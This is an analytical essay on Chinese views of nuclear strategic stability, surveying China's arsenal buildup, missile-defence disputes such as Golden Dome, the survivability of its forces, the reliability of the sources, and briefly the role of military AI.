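# Chinese strategic thinking on crisis stability and risk reduction in nuclear weapons and military AI

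## Nuclear stability, China's forces and the sources on Chinese thinking

China tested its first nuclear device in 1964, pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, and kept its arsenal small for decades. It is now building a much larger arsenal. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, counted more than 300 new silo-based intercontinental missiles in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024). The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, is also adopting artificial intelligence. Chinese officials say they want to reduce the risk of nuclear war. On 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), however, their joint statement contained no steps toward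 limiting arsenals or managing the risks.

Chinese strategists give several answers, which are hard to reconcile, to the question of whether a state can enlarge its nuclear arsenal, adopt military AI and still make war less likely. Arms control specialists tend to argue that more weapons stabilise the relationship with the United States as long as they only preserve China's ability to retaliate. On Zhao's reading, the political leadership regards Chinese strength as stabilising in itself because it sees American hostility as the source of danger. Military planners put more trust in managing a crisis once it has begun.

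The specialists are more worried about AI. Li Bin, a physicist and arms control scholar at Tsinghua University, writes in Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* that his Chinese colleagues accept that AI makes forces more efficient, fear that it makes accidental escalation more likely, and agree that humans must decide on any nuclear use. Xi and President Joe Biden also said in a 2024 statement that humans should make launch decisions. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) calls that statement helpful.

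### The basic terms

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A missile submarine that the attacker cannot find preserves this ability even if every land base is destroyed. Two states are mutually vulnerable when neither can prevent the other from retaliating, as was true of the United States and the Soviet Union for much of the Cold War. A state that wants to escape mutual vulnerability pursues damage limitation, which means trying to destroy or intercept enough of the enemy's weapons to make retaliation tolerable.

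Strategic stability, in the narrow sense, is a condition in which rivals have little incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons or to race for more of them. Two countries have it if, for example, their submarines are safe from each other and neither would gain by building more. The first part of strategic stability, crisis stability, means there is little pressure to use nuclear weapons first during a confrontation. After a collision between warships in the Taiwan Strait, for example, both governments could wait for the facts because neither would lose its missiles by waiting. The second part, arms race stability, means there is little pressure to add weapons in response to the other side. It is weak when, for example, one country builds interceptors and the other builds extra missiles to get past them.

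Some Chinese scholars define these terms differently. *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (Kaufman and Waidelich 2023), a survey of Chinese-language texts, quotes two definitions of crisis stability. Zou Zhibo and Liu Wei of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences define it as having communication channels that let both states resolve a crisis and restore their earlier relations. Yang Yuan, at the academy's university, defines it in terms of the risk that a conventional conflict turns nuclear. A hotline improves crisis stability under Zou and Liu's definition, but it may achieve little under Yang's if either side still fears that its weapons will be destroyed before it can launch them.

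No first use is China's pledge never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. For example, it would rule out a nuclear response if an enemy sank a Chinese aircraft carrier with conventional missiles. Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons after sensors detect an attack but before it lands, as when a satellite detects missiles heading for a silo field and the leadership launches the missiles in those silos before they are hit. The two are compatible in principle because the enemy has already fired, but if the warning were a false alarm, China's intended retaliation would be first use.

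### Two meanings of strategic stability

Li Bin divides Chinese experts into two schools by how they understand strategic stability. Men Honghua of Tongji University represents the holistic school, which treats it as a comprehensive condition of relations between states, with nuclear weapons as one factor among many. Li reports that this view has wide influence among international relations scholars and foreign policy practitioners. Li belongs to the other school and places the PLA scholar Lu Yin there too. Its members define strategic stability narrowly, as low incentives to launch a nuclear attack or enter an arms race. They take part in many of the nuclear dialogues with foreigners, though Li concedes that their academic influence is smaller.

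The division between the schools is less clear than this suggests. In a chapter of Li and Zhao (2016), *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, a collection of essays mostly by Chinese experts, Lu Yin reports a proposal to widen the concept into "grand strategic stability", which would include commercial ties in civilian nuclear energy and trust on non-proliferation. She adds that even Chinese arms control scholars find it very hard to understand the US-China case through nuclear issues alone.

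A habit of analysis that Li Bin describes in the same book may partly explain this. American analysts look for threats, meaning external enemies with the capability and intent to do harm, while Chinese analysts look for "challenges", meaning dangerous situations that can have domestic causes and need not be military. A 2008 defence white paper listed both American arms sales to Taiwan and developed countries' superiority in science and technology as challenges. Analysts who learned to think this way have no obvious reason to consider missiles separately from Taiwan or trade.

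Chinese leaders use "strategic stability" in the broad sense. In Beijing on 14 May 2026, Xi proposed to Trump a relationship of "constructive strategic stability", which he explained as cooperation, competition within proper limits, manageable differences and "expectable peace". The official readout, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), does not mention nuclear weapons, but includes a paragraph on Taiwan, which Xi called the most important issue in the relationship. Chinese scholars then argued that strategic stability between great powers must now extend beyond nuclear and military matters to politics, economics and technology, according to *The Deal Beijing Offered Trump*, a newsletter digest of Chinese commentary. Xi and Trump repeated the phrase at the White House in September, as Xinhua reported in *China,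 U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026).

Foreign researchers disagree about which sense of the term Chinese experts mostly use. According to an essay in a 2022 volume from Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, Chinese strategists generally stretch it to cover almost all of national security and foreign policy. Kaufman and Waidelich found that most of the texts they examined defined it by arms race stability and crisis stability. The findings probably differ because they draw on different writers, since a search for writing on deterrence will turn up deterrence specialists. Zhao argues that many Chinese nuclear experts have accepted the Western definition but Chinese political leaders never have, which could reconcile the two findings. The leaders' usage matters more for predicting what China will agree to.

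The mismatch complicates diplomacy. After Biden and Xi held a virtual summit in November 2021, the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that they had agreed to begin carrying forward discussion on strategic stability. An American official would take that to mean talks on missiles, warheads and warning times. Over the next few years, Chinese officials made it increasingly clear that they wanted the two countries to stabilise their political relationship before taking on nuclear issues. Americans could easily take this for stalling. But if Washington offers to discuss missile launches while American weapons continue to flow to Taiwan, a Chinese official could just as easily conclude that it has left the main source of instability off the agenda.

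China and the United States held one meeting on nuclear arms control, in November 2023. In July 2024 China broke off the talks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. This was counterproductive under the narrow definition of stability, because rivals need risk reduction most when relations are bad, but under the broad definition the arms sales had already damaged the stability that the two sides were discussing.

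The same thing happened in May 2026, when Trump told reporters on the flight home from Beijing that he had raised "denuclearization" with Xi and received "a very positive response". *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport 2026) notes that Foreign Minister Wang Yi's statement on the visit spoke of strategic stability and did not mention nuclear arms control. The White House then adopted the Chinese phrase in its own fact sheet. *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* (Liu) compares the two accounts. The American one focused on trade boards, aircraft and farm goods and left out Taiwan, while Wang tied stability to respect for China's "core interests", including Taiwan. Both governments could therefore announce agreement on strategic stability without having agreed on anything about nuclear weapons.

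Some failures had causes other than definitions. Li Bin writes in a Brookings essay that in 2001 the George W. Bush administration asked for strategic stability to be taken off the agenda of a long-running conference in Monterey, California. The Chinese government reportedly avoided official nuclear talks for years because it feared giving sensitive information to a stronger rival.

### Who speaks and who decides

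Xi Jinping has the final word, as head of the Communist Party and chairman of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the PLA. On 28 August 2026 China removed Zhang Youxia, the commission's second-in-command, and Liu Zhenli from the state commission. That left two of the original seven members active, including Xi, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). Acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many other senior posts that month, according to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily establish who now gives Xi military advice on nuclear matters.

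The Rocket Force operates China's land-based conventional and nuclear missiles. Xi raised it from a branch to a full service in December 2015. The navy and air force also have nuclear roles, and these services and the defence industry all gain from a larger programme. Chinese leaders usually give general directions on defence and leave the details to others. Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping gave directions to keep the nuclear force modest. Zhao argues that Xi has reversed this, and that officials who must guess at his wishes now have good reason to do more than he asked and little reason to do less.

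The PLA's Academy of Military Sciences and National Defense University produce the main textbooks on strategy, and their researchers meet foreign counterparts. One of these researchers, Lu Yin, has also advised the defence ministry's foreign affairs office. The China Academy of Engineering Physics has an arms control research division staffed by people with scientific training. Diplomats state the official position at the United Nations. State think tanks such as the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations provide policy analysis, and universities, notably Tsinghua and Renmin in Beijing, have a few nuclear specialists.

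These experts once had more influence. In the early years of the programme, leading weapons scientists had direct access to the top leaders, and many senior nuclear scientists later argued for restraint. According to Zhao, some senior civilian experts doubted that a massive investment in silos was wise, but they lost the argument to the military. Around 2016 there was a modest debate over whether to expand the arsenal at all, but Xi's personal interest in a stronger force made it irrelevant. Many specialists learned of the silo fields from foreign researchers, and some of China's general security experts dismissed the researchers' reports as Western disinformation.

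So the people whom foreigners meet most often are badly placed to explain what the leadership intends. Zhao's account also needs some caution, because it draws partly on private conversations with Chinese experts, who can describe their exclusion from the leadership's discussions much better than the discussions themselves.

### How good the evidence is

Evidence about the Chinese military is often indirect. In November 2026, observers identified new PLA theatre commanders from insignia and seating arrangements at a meeting in Beijing, as The Star reported in *China's new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026). Evidence about nuclear intentions is even thinner. As guides to what the leadership wants, the available kinds of evidence rank roughly as follows.

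1. Leaders' speeches and instructions come first, because the whole system has to act on them. Single words can matter: in March 2021 Xi told military delegates to "accelerate" the building of high-level strategic deterrent systems, a word absent from the five-year plan of the same period. But leaders speak in generalities, and their more revealing remarks tend to arrive second-hand. Xi's comments on nuclear weapons to missile officers in 2012 reached outsiders through Sun Mingfu, a professor at the Rocket Force's command college.

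2. Defence white papers and ministry statements give the government's formal position. In 2019 the defence white paper added "strategic counterbalance", the use of strategic military power to restrain a stronger rival, to the Rocket Force's mission. The drafters write partly for foreign readers and leave out what is awkward. When researchers abroad revealed the silo fields, the government declined to comment and state media dismissed the silos as windmills. Officials later denied any significant expansion.

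3. The *Science of Military Strategy* shows what senior officers study. The Academy of Military Sciences published an edition in 2013 and the National Defense University published others in 2015, 2017 and 2020. These are the works of military academics at two institutions. They are not war plans, and a passage in one edition may reflect little more than its editors' views.

4. Leaked or older PLA manuals are franker, since their authors wrote for other officers. Texts that came to light in the mid-2000s show a missile force ready to threaten nuclear use in reply to major conventional attacks, which sits uneasily with the public account of no first use. They also describe the force of some twenty years ago. Outsiders cannot tell how much of them still applies.

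5. Interviews and unofficial dialogues bring out doubts that nobody would print, such as the puzzlement of many Chinese specialists over the military purpose of the buildup. The speakers often lack inside knowledge, and readers have no means of checking an anonymous remark.

6. Journal articles set out Chinese arguments most fully, and they suffer most from political pressure. Xi has warned against "baseless criticism of the central authority", and specialists now publish many attacks on rivals' policies and few reflections on China's own. Agreement in print is therefore weak evidence of agreement. Disagreement in print deserves more credit, and there is still some: Kaufman and Waidelich found significant debate over how large an arsenal China needs.

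7. Foreign intelligence estimates come last for intentions, though they are among the best evidence of what China has built. Even there they can move sharply. In 2020 the Pentagon put the stockpile in the low 200s and thought it might double by 2030; a year later it projected 1,000 warheads or more by the same date. A count of missiles also leaves their purpose open.

Translation is a problem with all the Chinese sources. The usual word for deterrence, *weishe*, can mean dissuading an enemy from acting, but many authors also use it for forcing an enemy to act. Li Bin, who has identified nine overlapping Chinese terms in this area, thinks "coercion" is often the better English word. A statement that China must strengthen its "deterrence" sounds defensive, but replacing the word with "coercion" makes it sound like a threat. Kaufman and Waidelich usually choose "deterrence" unless the context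 clearly requires another word.

Western readers also see only a selection of Chinese writing. Kaufman and Waidelich, working under a US Navy contract, read about four dozen publications, mostly from 2017 to 2022. They chose them to show a range of opinion and state that the sample is not perfectly representative. Li and Zhao's volume was written for a project of an American think tank, and many of its contributors had studied or held fellowships abroad, so it probably leaves out officers who distrust such contacts. The book is also dated. Lu Yin wrote in it that because of no first use, China did not need a huge arsenal or weapons on hair-trigger alert. By 2024, Zhao was describing a large buildup and a growing interest in launching under attack.

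Comparing sources with different flaws is useful. Xi's early instructions to strengthen the missile force, together with the silos that foreign researchers later found, make it very likely that the buildup was a deliberate decision from the top. The sources conflict on what China would do with those missiles if it were losing a war over Taiwan. The public pledge rules out first use, but the older manuals discuss how to make a threat of first use believable.

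## The arms control specialists' view: stability rests on mutual vulnerability

The specialists who define strategic stability narrowly, among them Li Bin, Lu Yin, Wu Riqiang, Hu Gaochen and Fan Jishe, start from a large imbalance. Li and Wu (2024), in *U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis-à-vis China*, put the inventories at 5,244 American warheads and 500 Chinese ones. The specialists do not conclude that China must catch up, because a small force can deter a much larger one if some of it will survive and reach its targets. A government that expects even a few nuclear weapons to land on its cities has a strong reason not to attack. Kaufman and Waidelich found that most Chinese authors therefore see no need for a "medium" nuclear power to match a "great" one. Hu calls this condition "asymmetric nuclear stability".

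On this view, the danger comes from the stronger side. Niu (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons and China's National Security*, cites Fan among others for the claim that China's arsenal has had the same purpose since 1964, to deter nuclear attack and nuclear blackmail. American vulnerability, however, can change. If the United States could destroy or intercept nearly all of China's nuclear weapons, its leaders could threaten China while expecting retaliation they could tolerate, and both governments would know this in a crisis. Li and Nie (2009), in *An Investigation of China – U.S. Strategic Stability*, already saw growing American interest in nuclear coercion.

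Chinese arms control specialists think deterrence requires less certainty of retaliation than American planners did in the Cold War. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary for most of the 1960s, defined "assured destruction" as the ability to destroy 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry after absorbing an all-out attack. China has relied on what Wu, in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, calls "first strike uncertainty", meaning an attacker cannot be confident of destroying every Chinese weapon.

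Suppose, for illustration, that China has 20 missiles and an attacker has an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 20 is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36 percent, so at least one missile probably survives. If the attacker's chance against each missile increases to 99 percent, the chance of destroying all 20 rises to about 82 percent. A modest improvement in American targeting could therefore remove most of the uncertainty about whether any missile would survive, which explains why Chinese specialists follow American sensors so closely.

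### Hiding a small force

China acquired long-range nuclear weapons in the 1980s and for a long time kept very few of them. According to Li Bin's Brookings essay, it could protect them only through "quantitative ambiguity", which meant not disclosing how many it had. If American planners had located 20 missiles, they could plan to destroy all 20 but could not rule out another five. The method cost almost nothing, but it depended on the other side being unable to count the missiles, and American satellites got better at photographing fixed sites. Li writes that ambiguity alone was eventually no longer enough.

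China then made its missiles mobile. A truck can move after a satellite has photographed it, and darkness or cloud can hide it from optical and infrared sensors. Li and Wu worry about a different sensor, the space-based ground moving target indicator, a radar that measures the frequency of its own echoes. A vehicle moving towards or away from the satellite shifts the frequency and the ground does not, so the radar can filter out the ground. Designs from around 2000 envisaged about twenty satellites at an altitude of 1,000 kilometres. Each could detect a large missile truck up to 2,800 kilometres away and track it for more than ten minutes before the next satellite took over.

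Such a radar can't detect a truck once it stops, though an attacker might need only its last known position. A mobile launcher also has less time to get away from missiles fired from submarines near China, because they arrive sooner. Li and Nie make this point in an article that the Union of Concerned Scientists (2009), an American group, summarised and published in translation.

China's submarines have been loud, although submarines should be the safest place to hide nuclear weapons. Wu (2011), in *Survivability of China's Sea-Based Nuclear Forces*, judged the Type 094 missile submarine vulnerable even in shallow water. Li and Wu cite a 2009 US Navy intelligence comparison that ranked it noisier than the Delta III, a Soviet Cold War submarine. To reach the open Pacific, Chinese submarines must also pass through straits between islands that the United States and its allies control. Listening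 devices on the seabed there can detect even very quiet boats as they pass overhead. Li and Wu add that AI now lets unmanned vessels join the search, including one that can operate for three months without human intervention.

Longer-range missiles reduce the problem because the submarine can stay near home. The older JL-2, with a reported range of 7,200 kilometres, cannot reach the continental United States from the Chinese coast. Li and Wu put the range of the newer JL-3 at 9,700 kilometres, barely enough to hit the American northwest from waters near Qingdao. On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a missile into the Pacific. A newspaper commentary, *中国战略核力量越强，地区和平就越有保障* (2026), reported that the missile was very probably a JL-3 and put its range above 10,000 kilometres.

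Much of this case concerns what the United States might build. When Li and Wu wrote, the United States had not managed to deploy the space radar, and they expected a prototype in about a year. Li and Zhao describe a particular Chinese fear of "technical lagging", that another country will master a military technology China lacks. Submarines and missiles take decades to develop, so China would respond too late if it waited for the American system to work.

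### The missile defence calculation

Chinese specialists worry most about missile defence. The American homeland system had 44 to 64 interceptors when Li and Wu wrote. If the United States fires four at each incoming warhead, 64 interceptors can engage 16 warheads. Li and Wu argue that this capacity should be compared with the warheads China would have left after an American first strike, not with its full stockpile of 500, against which it looks harmless.

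The argument can be written as a formula: the number of warheads that arrive equals the number able to reach the United States, times the share that survives a first strike, times the share that works, minus the number intercepted. The table below uses invented figures for two Chinese forces, one of 50 warheads and one of 400. It assumes that 80 percent of the surviving warheads work and that the defence stops up to 16, a generous estimate of its performance.

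| Share surviving a first strike | Force of 50: working warheads | Force of 50: warheads that arrive | Force of 400: working warheads | Force of 400: warheads that arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 10% | 4 | 0 | 32 | 16 |
| 20% | 8 | 0 | 64 | 48 |
| 50% | 20 | 4 | 160 | 144 |

The small force gets no warheads through unless more than 40 percent of it survives, while the larger force needs more than 5 percent to survive. Near that lower threshold, doubling the survival rate from 10 to 20 percent triples the number of arriving warheads from 16 to 48. A Chinese planner who cannot tell whether the survival rate is 5 or 20 percent therefore cannot tell whether a force of 400 would deliver no warheads or 48.

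The calculation also explains why Chinese specialists treat anti-submarine sensors and interceptors as linked problems. A lower survival rate leaves fewer missiles for the interceptors to stop. Wu (2015) argued that even a small defence could neutralise a small arsenal, and added that China worries about how the US system will develop because the United States accepts no limits on its size.

Real interceptors are much less reliable than those in the table, mainly because of decoys. In space a light balloon travels like a warhead, and a defence that cannot tell them apart must shoot at both. If each of the 20 working warheads in the bottom row flew with one convincing decoy, the 16 engagements would on average stop eight warheads, and 12 would arrive instead of four. Wu (2014) argued in *美国亚太反导系统对中国安全的影响及中国的对策* that the threat therefore depends on how well the defence can identify warheads.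 Wu considered the system's effectiveness low and the threat limited at that time, and recommended small, highly mobile missiles and better decoys.

This is why a radar in South Korea could cause a crisis between Beijing and Washington. A cheap decoy has to resemble a warhead only from the front, because American radars usually view it from there. The THAAD missile defence radar, which the United States and South Korea agreed in 2016 to deploy, would view Chinese warheads from behind as they flew toward America. Li and Wu acknowledge that China could make the backs of its decoys convincing too, so the radar would make Chinese retaliation more expensive but not impossible.

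### Wu Riqiang's model and what has changed since

Wu, who designed missiles before becoming a scholar, tested the survival of China's forces more rigorously. *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu, 2020) uses a simplified nuclear exchange model to estimate how well China could have retaliated after a first strike by the Soviet Union in 1984 or by the United States in 2000 or 2010. It finds that Chinese retaliation had been, and remained, "far from assured". The 2010 force was close to the small one in the table. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) put it at about 155 warheads for land-based missiles, with roughly 50 missiles able to reach the continental United States.

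Wu concludes that China has a very low standard for effective deterrence. The Belfer Center's announcement of *Merits of Uncertainty*, a Harvard seminar on the same model, gives two reasons. Chinese thinking relies on the nuclear taboo, the strong norm against using these weapons, and it puts political control of the weapons ahead of their survival. The modelling is good evidence that China's force was vulnerable, but it cannot establish that the small chance of retaliation kept China safe, since the United States may have had no wish to attack.

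Wu's latest case predates the new silo fields and is now badly out of date. The Pentagon's estimate of the Chinese stockpile tripled between 2020 and 2024, to 600 warheads, according to the Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026). In September 2025 China paraded nuclear missiles for launch from land, sea and air together for the first time. Some Chinese commentators had already declared the problem of retaliating after a nuclear attack solved. In November 2020 a former PLA senior colonel described two decades of work to ensure that China could hit back, according to Liu's *China now has the nuclear strength to hit back* (2020).

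Li and Wu are less confident that a larger arsenal would help. They argue that the survivability of Chinese weapons would change little if either side altered its arsenal by half, because the United States would still have so many more. They think American intelligence matters more and that China should rely on measures such as hiding its weapons. This is plausible for the share of weapons that survives, but at any given share, a larger force leaves more surviving weapons for a defence of fixed size to stop. So by the school's own reasoning, a larger arsenal does help, which makes it harder for its members to argue against the buildup.

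### Golden Dome

On 27 January 2025 Trump ordered a missile shield for the American homeland, which became known as Golden Dome. In May he set a goal of completing it by the end of 2029. Guo Xiaobing, who directs arms control research at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, wrote in *U.S. Golden Dome Threatens Global Security* (2025) that the system is explicitly directed at "peer" or "near-peer" competitors. Li Bin reports Guo's point that the United States had never before said this publicly about its strategic missile defence. Li writes that, from a Chinese perspective, the statement amounts to publicly abandoning strategic stability.

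That conclusion follows from the school's definition of stability as mutual vulnerability. Under that definition, a government rejects stability when it announces that it intends to stop a major power's missiles, even if the system never works. Two Chinese scholars quoted in *Golden Dome for America*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, called the programme a "fundamental break" with the earlier focus on rogue states.

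The other main complaint, as a China Daily comment noted, is about space-based interceptors. They would attack missiles in the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight while the engines burn, before a missile can release any decoys. Boost-phase interceptors on land or at sea cannot get close enough to missiles launched from deep inside China, but satellites pass over every launch site. Well before Golden Dome, Luo Xi of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences argued in *美国导弹防御助推段拦截技术及其战略影响* (2019) that reliable boost-phase interception would weaken an opponent's retaliation and damage both crisis stability and arms race stability.

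China and Russia described the scenario behind the calculation in a joint statement on 8 May 2025, accusing Washington of seeking the means to strike first and then defend against a "radically weakened retaliatory strike". They also objected to plans to disable missiles before launch. *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique* (Liang, 2025) reports that the two governments said the American approach created severe obstacles to nuclear arms control. Xi and Putin criticised Golden Dome again in Beijing on 20 May 2026 (GDELT Cloud, *Xi and Putin warn U.S. Golden Dome nuclear plan threatens stability*, 2026), six days after Xi had offered Trump "constructive strategic stability".

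Many Chinese commentators doubt that Golden Dome will work. Van Oudenaren (2025), in *China's Responses to the U.S. "Golden Dome" Missile Defense Initiative*, describes an article on a state-run website that cites two American estimates. The American Physical Society calculated that stopping ten solid-fuel intercontinental missiles would take 16,000 interceptors. A former official of the US Space Force's development agency suggested that the country could assemble 273 interceptors within months and achieve a 96 percent success rate. The article concluded that Golden Dome would undermine stability either way, because even a failed shield would reveal American recklessness. This last argument is weak, because a shield that cannot stop ten missiles does not threaten China's ability to retaliate and should be tolerable under the school's own definition of stability.

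### The American reply and Li Bin's answer

For two decades American officials said that homeland missile defence was defensive and meant to stop a few missiles from countries such as North Korea. Li and Wu reply that China should judge the system by what it can do. The United States chose to intercept missiles in the middle of their flight, with interceptors in Alaska and California. Because China and North Korea are neighbours, those interceptors can engage missiles from either. American scientists had proposed boost-phase defences that could have stopped North Korean missiles but not Chinese ones, and policymakers rejected them. Li and Wu argue that this is why American officials tell China that the system is not aimed at it but never explain why it could not be used against Chinese missiles.

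The argument about geography is sound, but the standard behind it applies to both countries. If capability matters more than declared intent, American planners may also disregard China's assurances and count its silos. Van Oudenaren notes that Chinese criticism of Golden Dome omits China's own contribution to the problem, including its rapid missile buildup and reluctance to join arms control talks.

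Golden Dome's defenders make a similar case. CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity with China and Russia?* argues that Beijing and Moscow had spent years shifting the balance in their favour. Zhang's *Golden Dome* (2025), a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, points to Chinese work on a fractional orbital bombardment system, which puts a weapon briefly into orbit to approach from an unexpected direction. Chinese specialists could answer that such weapons are a way to get around missile defence. The two sides would then be arguing about who started the competition, which the theory of mutual vulnerability cannot settle.

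The deeper disagreement is over whether the United States should accept its vulnerability to Chinese nuclear retaliation. Li describes one American school that regards China's ability to retaliate as "a fact of life" and another that insists the United States cannot accept it, partly for fear that a secure China would use conventional forces more boldly. Successive US administrations have avoided choosing between these positions. Glaser and Fetter (2016) quote Chinese experts as saying that if Washington could not say whether it accepted mutual vulnerability, something "must be seriously wrong in the relationship".

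Li argues that the United States cannot coherently invite China to talk about strategic stability while building systems to escape it. One explanation, Li suggests, is that the Americans who attend the nuclear dialogues often favour stability but cannot stop their government from buying the weapons. Li concludes that China has to make its deterrent more credible. In *Issues in Sino-US Nuclear Relations*, Wu (2013) observed that Chinese scholars generally see more survivable weapons as good for stability, while most Westerners worry that new Chinese forces will make a crisis more likely to escalate.

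### What the school predicts about arms races

Kaufman and Waidelich summarise the central prediction that if the stronger side undermines the weaker side's ability to retaliate, the weaker side must upgrade its forces, and an arms race follows. On this calculation, space-based interceptors, or a large increase in other interceptors, should lead China to add warheads. New radars around China should lead it to build better decoys. A working space radar should lead to more launchers and more hiding places for them, and better submarine tracking should lead to quieter submarines and longer-range missiles. *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2015) describes two ways China might respond to American advances: enlarging its force, or changing its strategy, for example to launch on warning.

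China would probably slow its nuclear buildup if the United States stopped trying to limit damage from Chinese retaliation. Li writes that if Washington also acknowledged China's ability to retaliate, the two countries could maintain an asymmetric stability. US assurances alone would probably achieve little, since Li and Wu already discount declared intentions. A binding limit on interceptors, even a fairly high one, would probably achieve more, because US missile defence would no longer have the open-ended future that Wu complained of in 2015. A defence designed so that it could not reach Chinese missiles would probably also achieve more than assurances. Zhao (2020) argued in *Narrowing the U.S.-China Gap on Missile Defense* that clearing up some misperceptions on both sides could also help forestall an arms race.

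The school once expected China's response to missile defence to be inexpensive, and in 2009 Li and Nie recommended low-cost countermeasures. Chinese scholars had openly debated whether to respond with more weapons at all when the United States abandoned the treaty limiting missile defences in the early 2000s. In 2000, Shi Yinhong, a prominent international relations scholar, had proposed that China let the United States build its missile defences and refrain from a massive arms increase. Niu writes that by the 2020s only arguments for a larger force could be heard.

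These predictions are clearer about the direction of change in China's arsenal than about its size. No member of the school has published a number of warheads that would be enough, because the calculation depends on a survival rate that nobody knows and a defence that does not yet exist. Almost any expansion is therefore consistent with the theory. The CSIS survey predicts that Chinese officials will treat Golden Dome as vindication of a buildup they had already chosen, which would make Golden Dome's effect on the pace of that buildup hard to detect.

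Chinese experts told American counterparts in Shanghai in March 2024 that a bigger arsenal should make China less inclined to adopt launch on warning. They reasoned that only a country with a very small and insecure force needs to fire before it is hit. But that same year Tong Zhao described growing interest in launching under attack, which is some evidence against their prediction.

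## The leadership's view: greater strength brings stability

The specialists judge China's arsenal by how much of it would survive an attack. According to Zhao, Xi and the officials around him also care about how it looks to Washington. They believe that the United States wants to hold China back and will accept peaceful coexistence only when China looks too strong to contain. They therefore expect visible strategic power to deter an attack and also to calm the whole relationship, including disputes over Taiwan, trade and human rights.

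No Chinese leader has published this argument in full. Zhao reconstructed it from speeches, military textbooks, state media and private conversations, and concedes that senior officials never explain the logic. The evidence is much stronger for some parts of the argument than for others.

### Nuclear weapons as political weapons

Chinese leaders have valued nuclear weapons for their political effect from the beginning. In 1964 Mao complained that imperialist countries "look down upon us because we don't have atomic bombs". That year he had to decide whether to test China's first device as soon as it was ready or wait until scientists had made progress towards a usable weapon and produced more fissile material. Waiting made more technical sense, because an early test would alert China's enemies while China still had nothing to retaliate with. Mao said that the main role of nuclear weapons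 was to "scare people", and he chose the early test because he wanted to frighten China's enemies soon.

Deng said in 1988 that without its bombs and satellites China would not have been called a major power with significant influence. Jiang Zemin, China's leader in the 1990s, wanted a "lean and effective" nuclear force "commensurate with China's great power status", and his successor, Hu Jintao, used very similar language. In 2016 Xi called nuclear weapons a "strategic pillar" of that status.

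Most of these remarks concern prestige. A leader can think the bomb raises China's standing without thinking a bigger arsenal would change American policy. Xi's predecessors kept the force small, so a belief in the political value of nuclear weapons does not by itself explain why China would want hundreds more missiles.

Sun Mingfu, the Rocket Force professor, wrote in 2014 that Xi had described nuclear weapons to missile officers as strategic, deterrent and political weapons that play a constant role in political, diplomatic and military struggles. Zhao notes that Xi listed political struggles first and military ones last. Xi also reportedly praised Russia for prioritizing its nuclear forces while its economy declined, even though it had to "tighten its belt and do nothing else".

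The plainest statement of this view comes from an anonymous source close to Xi, whom the Wall Street Journal quoted as saying that an "inferior nuclear capability could only lead to growing U.S. pressure on China". If the quotation is accurate, people near the top believe the size of China's arsenal directly affects how the United States treats China in general.

### Strategic counterbalance

The official term for restraining a stronger rival in this way is "strategic counterbalance". The missile force seems to have adopted the term early in Xi's tenure, after his internal speeches. On 31 December 2015, the day the Rocket Force was founded, Xi instructed it to "enhance strategic counterbalance capabilities".

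Soon after Xi visited the Rocket Force's headquarters in 2016, the military's newspaper, the PLA Daily, ran an editorial calling the force "the trump card to awe and intimidate adversaries". According to the editorial, a stronger Rocket Force could better counterbalance strong militaries and protect China's "sovereignty, security, and development interests". Development interests include economic growth, which other countries can threaten without using military force. An American ban on selling advanced chips to China could count as such a threat.

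Counterbalance does not require as many warheads as the United States has. Xi reportedly spoke in 2012 of "asymmetric" counterbalance, which Zhao takes to mean that China should aim at the enemy's most vulnerable military points, in any domain, and that it need not match the enemy's numbers. Sun wrote that China could make a strong enemy hesitate without numerical equality if it had "equivalent strategic means and credible combat capabilities". It is unclear whether he was reporting Xi's opinion or giving his own. In 2022 General Xu Qiliang, then a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, called the strategic deterrent system the "ballast" in struggles between major powers and endorsed "selective development".

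These statements count against the suspicion, common among American experts, that Xi has already decided to match the American arsenal. But they set no upper limit on China's arsenal, and the official terms are vague. Official descriptions of the DF-41, a nuclear intercontinental missile, now credit it with "strategic counterbalance", "strategic deterrent and control" and "strategic decisive victory". Officials have not authoritatively defined any of these terms.

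### Static and dynamic deterrence

The 2013 edition of the Academy of Military Sciences' *Science of Military Strategy* provides some theory for using strategic forces politically. It distinguishes wartime "dynamic" deterrence, which Zhao identifies with what Western writers usually mean by deterrence, from peacetime "static" deterrence. In static deterrence, a state uses its overall national power, especially its strategic military power, to "maintain strategic balance with the enemy" over a fairly long period.

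China would be practicing dynamic deterrence if it put its missile brigades on higher alert during a war over Taiwan to stop the United States from widening the fighting. Static deterrence would include parading new missiles years before any crisis to convince American officials that China was too strong to contain. The September 2025 parade of nuclear missiles fits this description.

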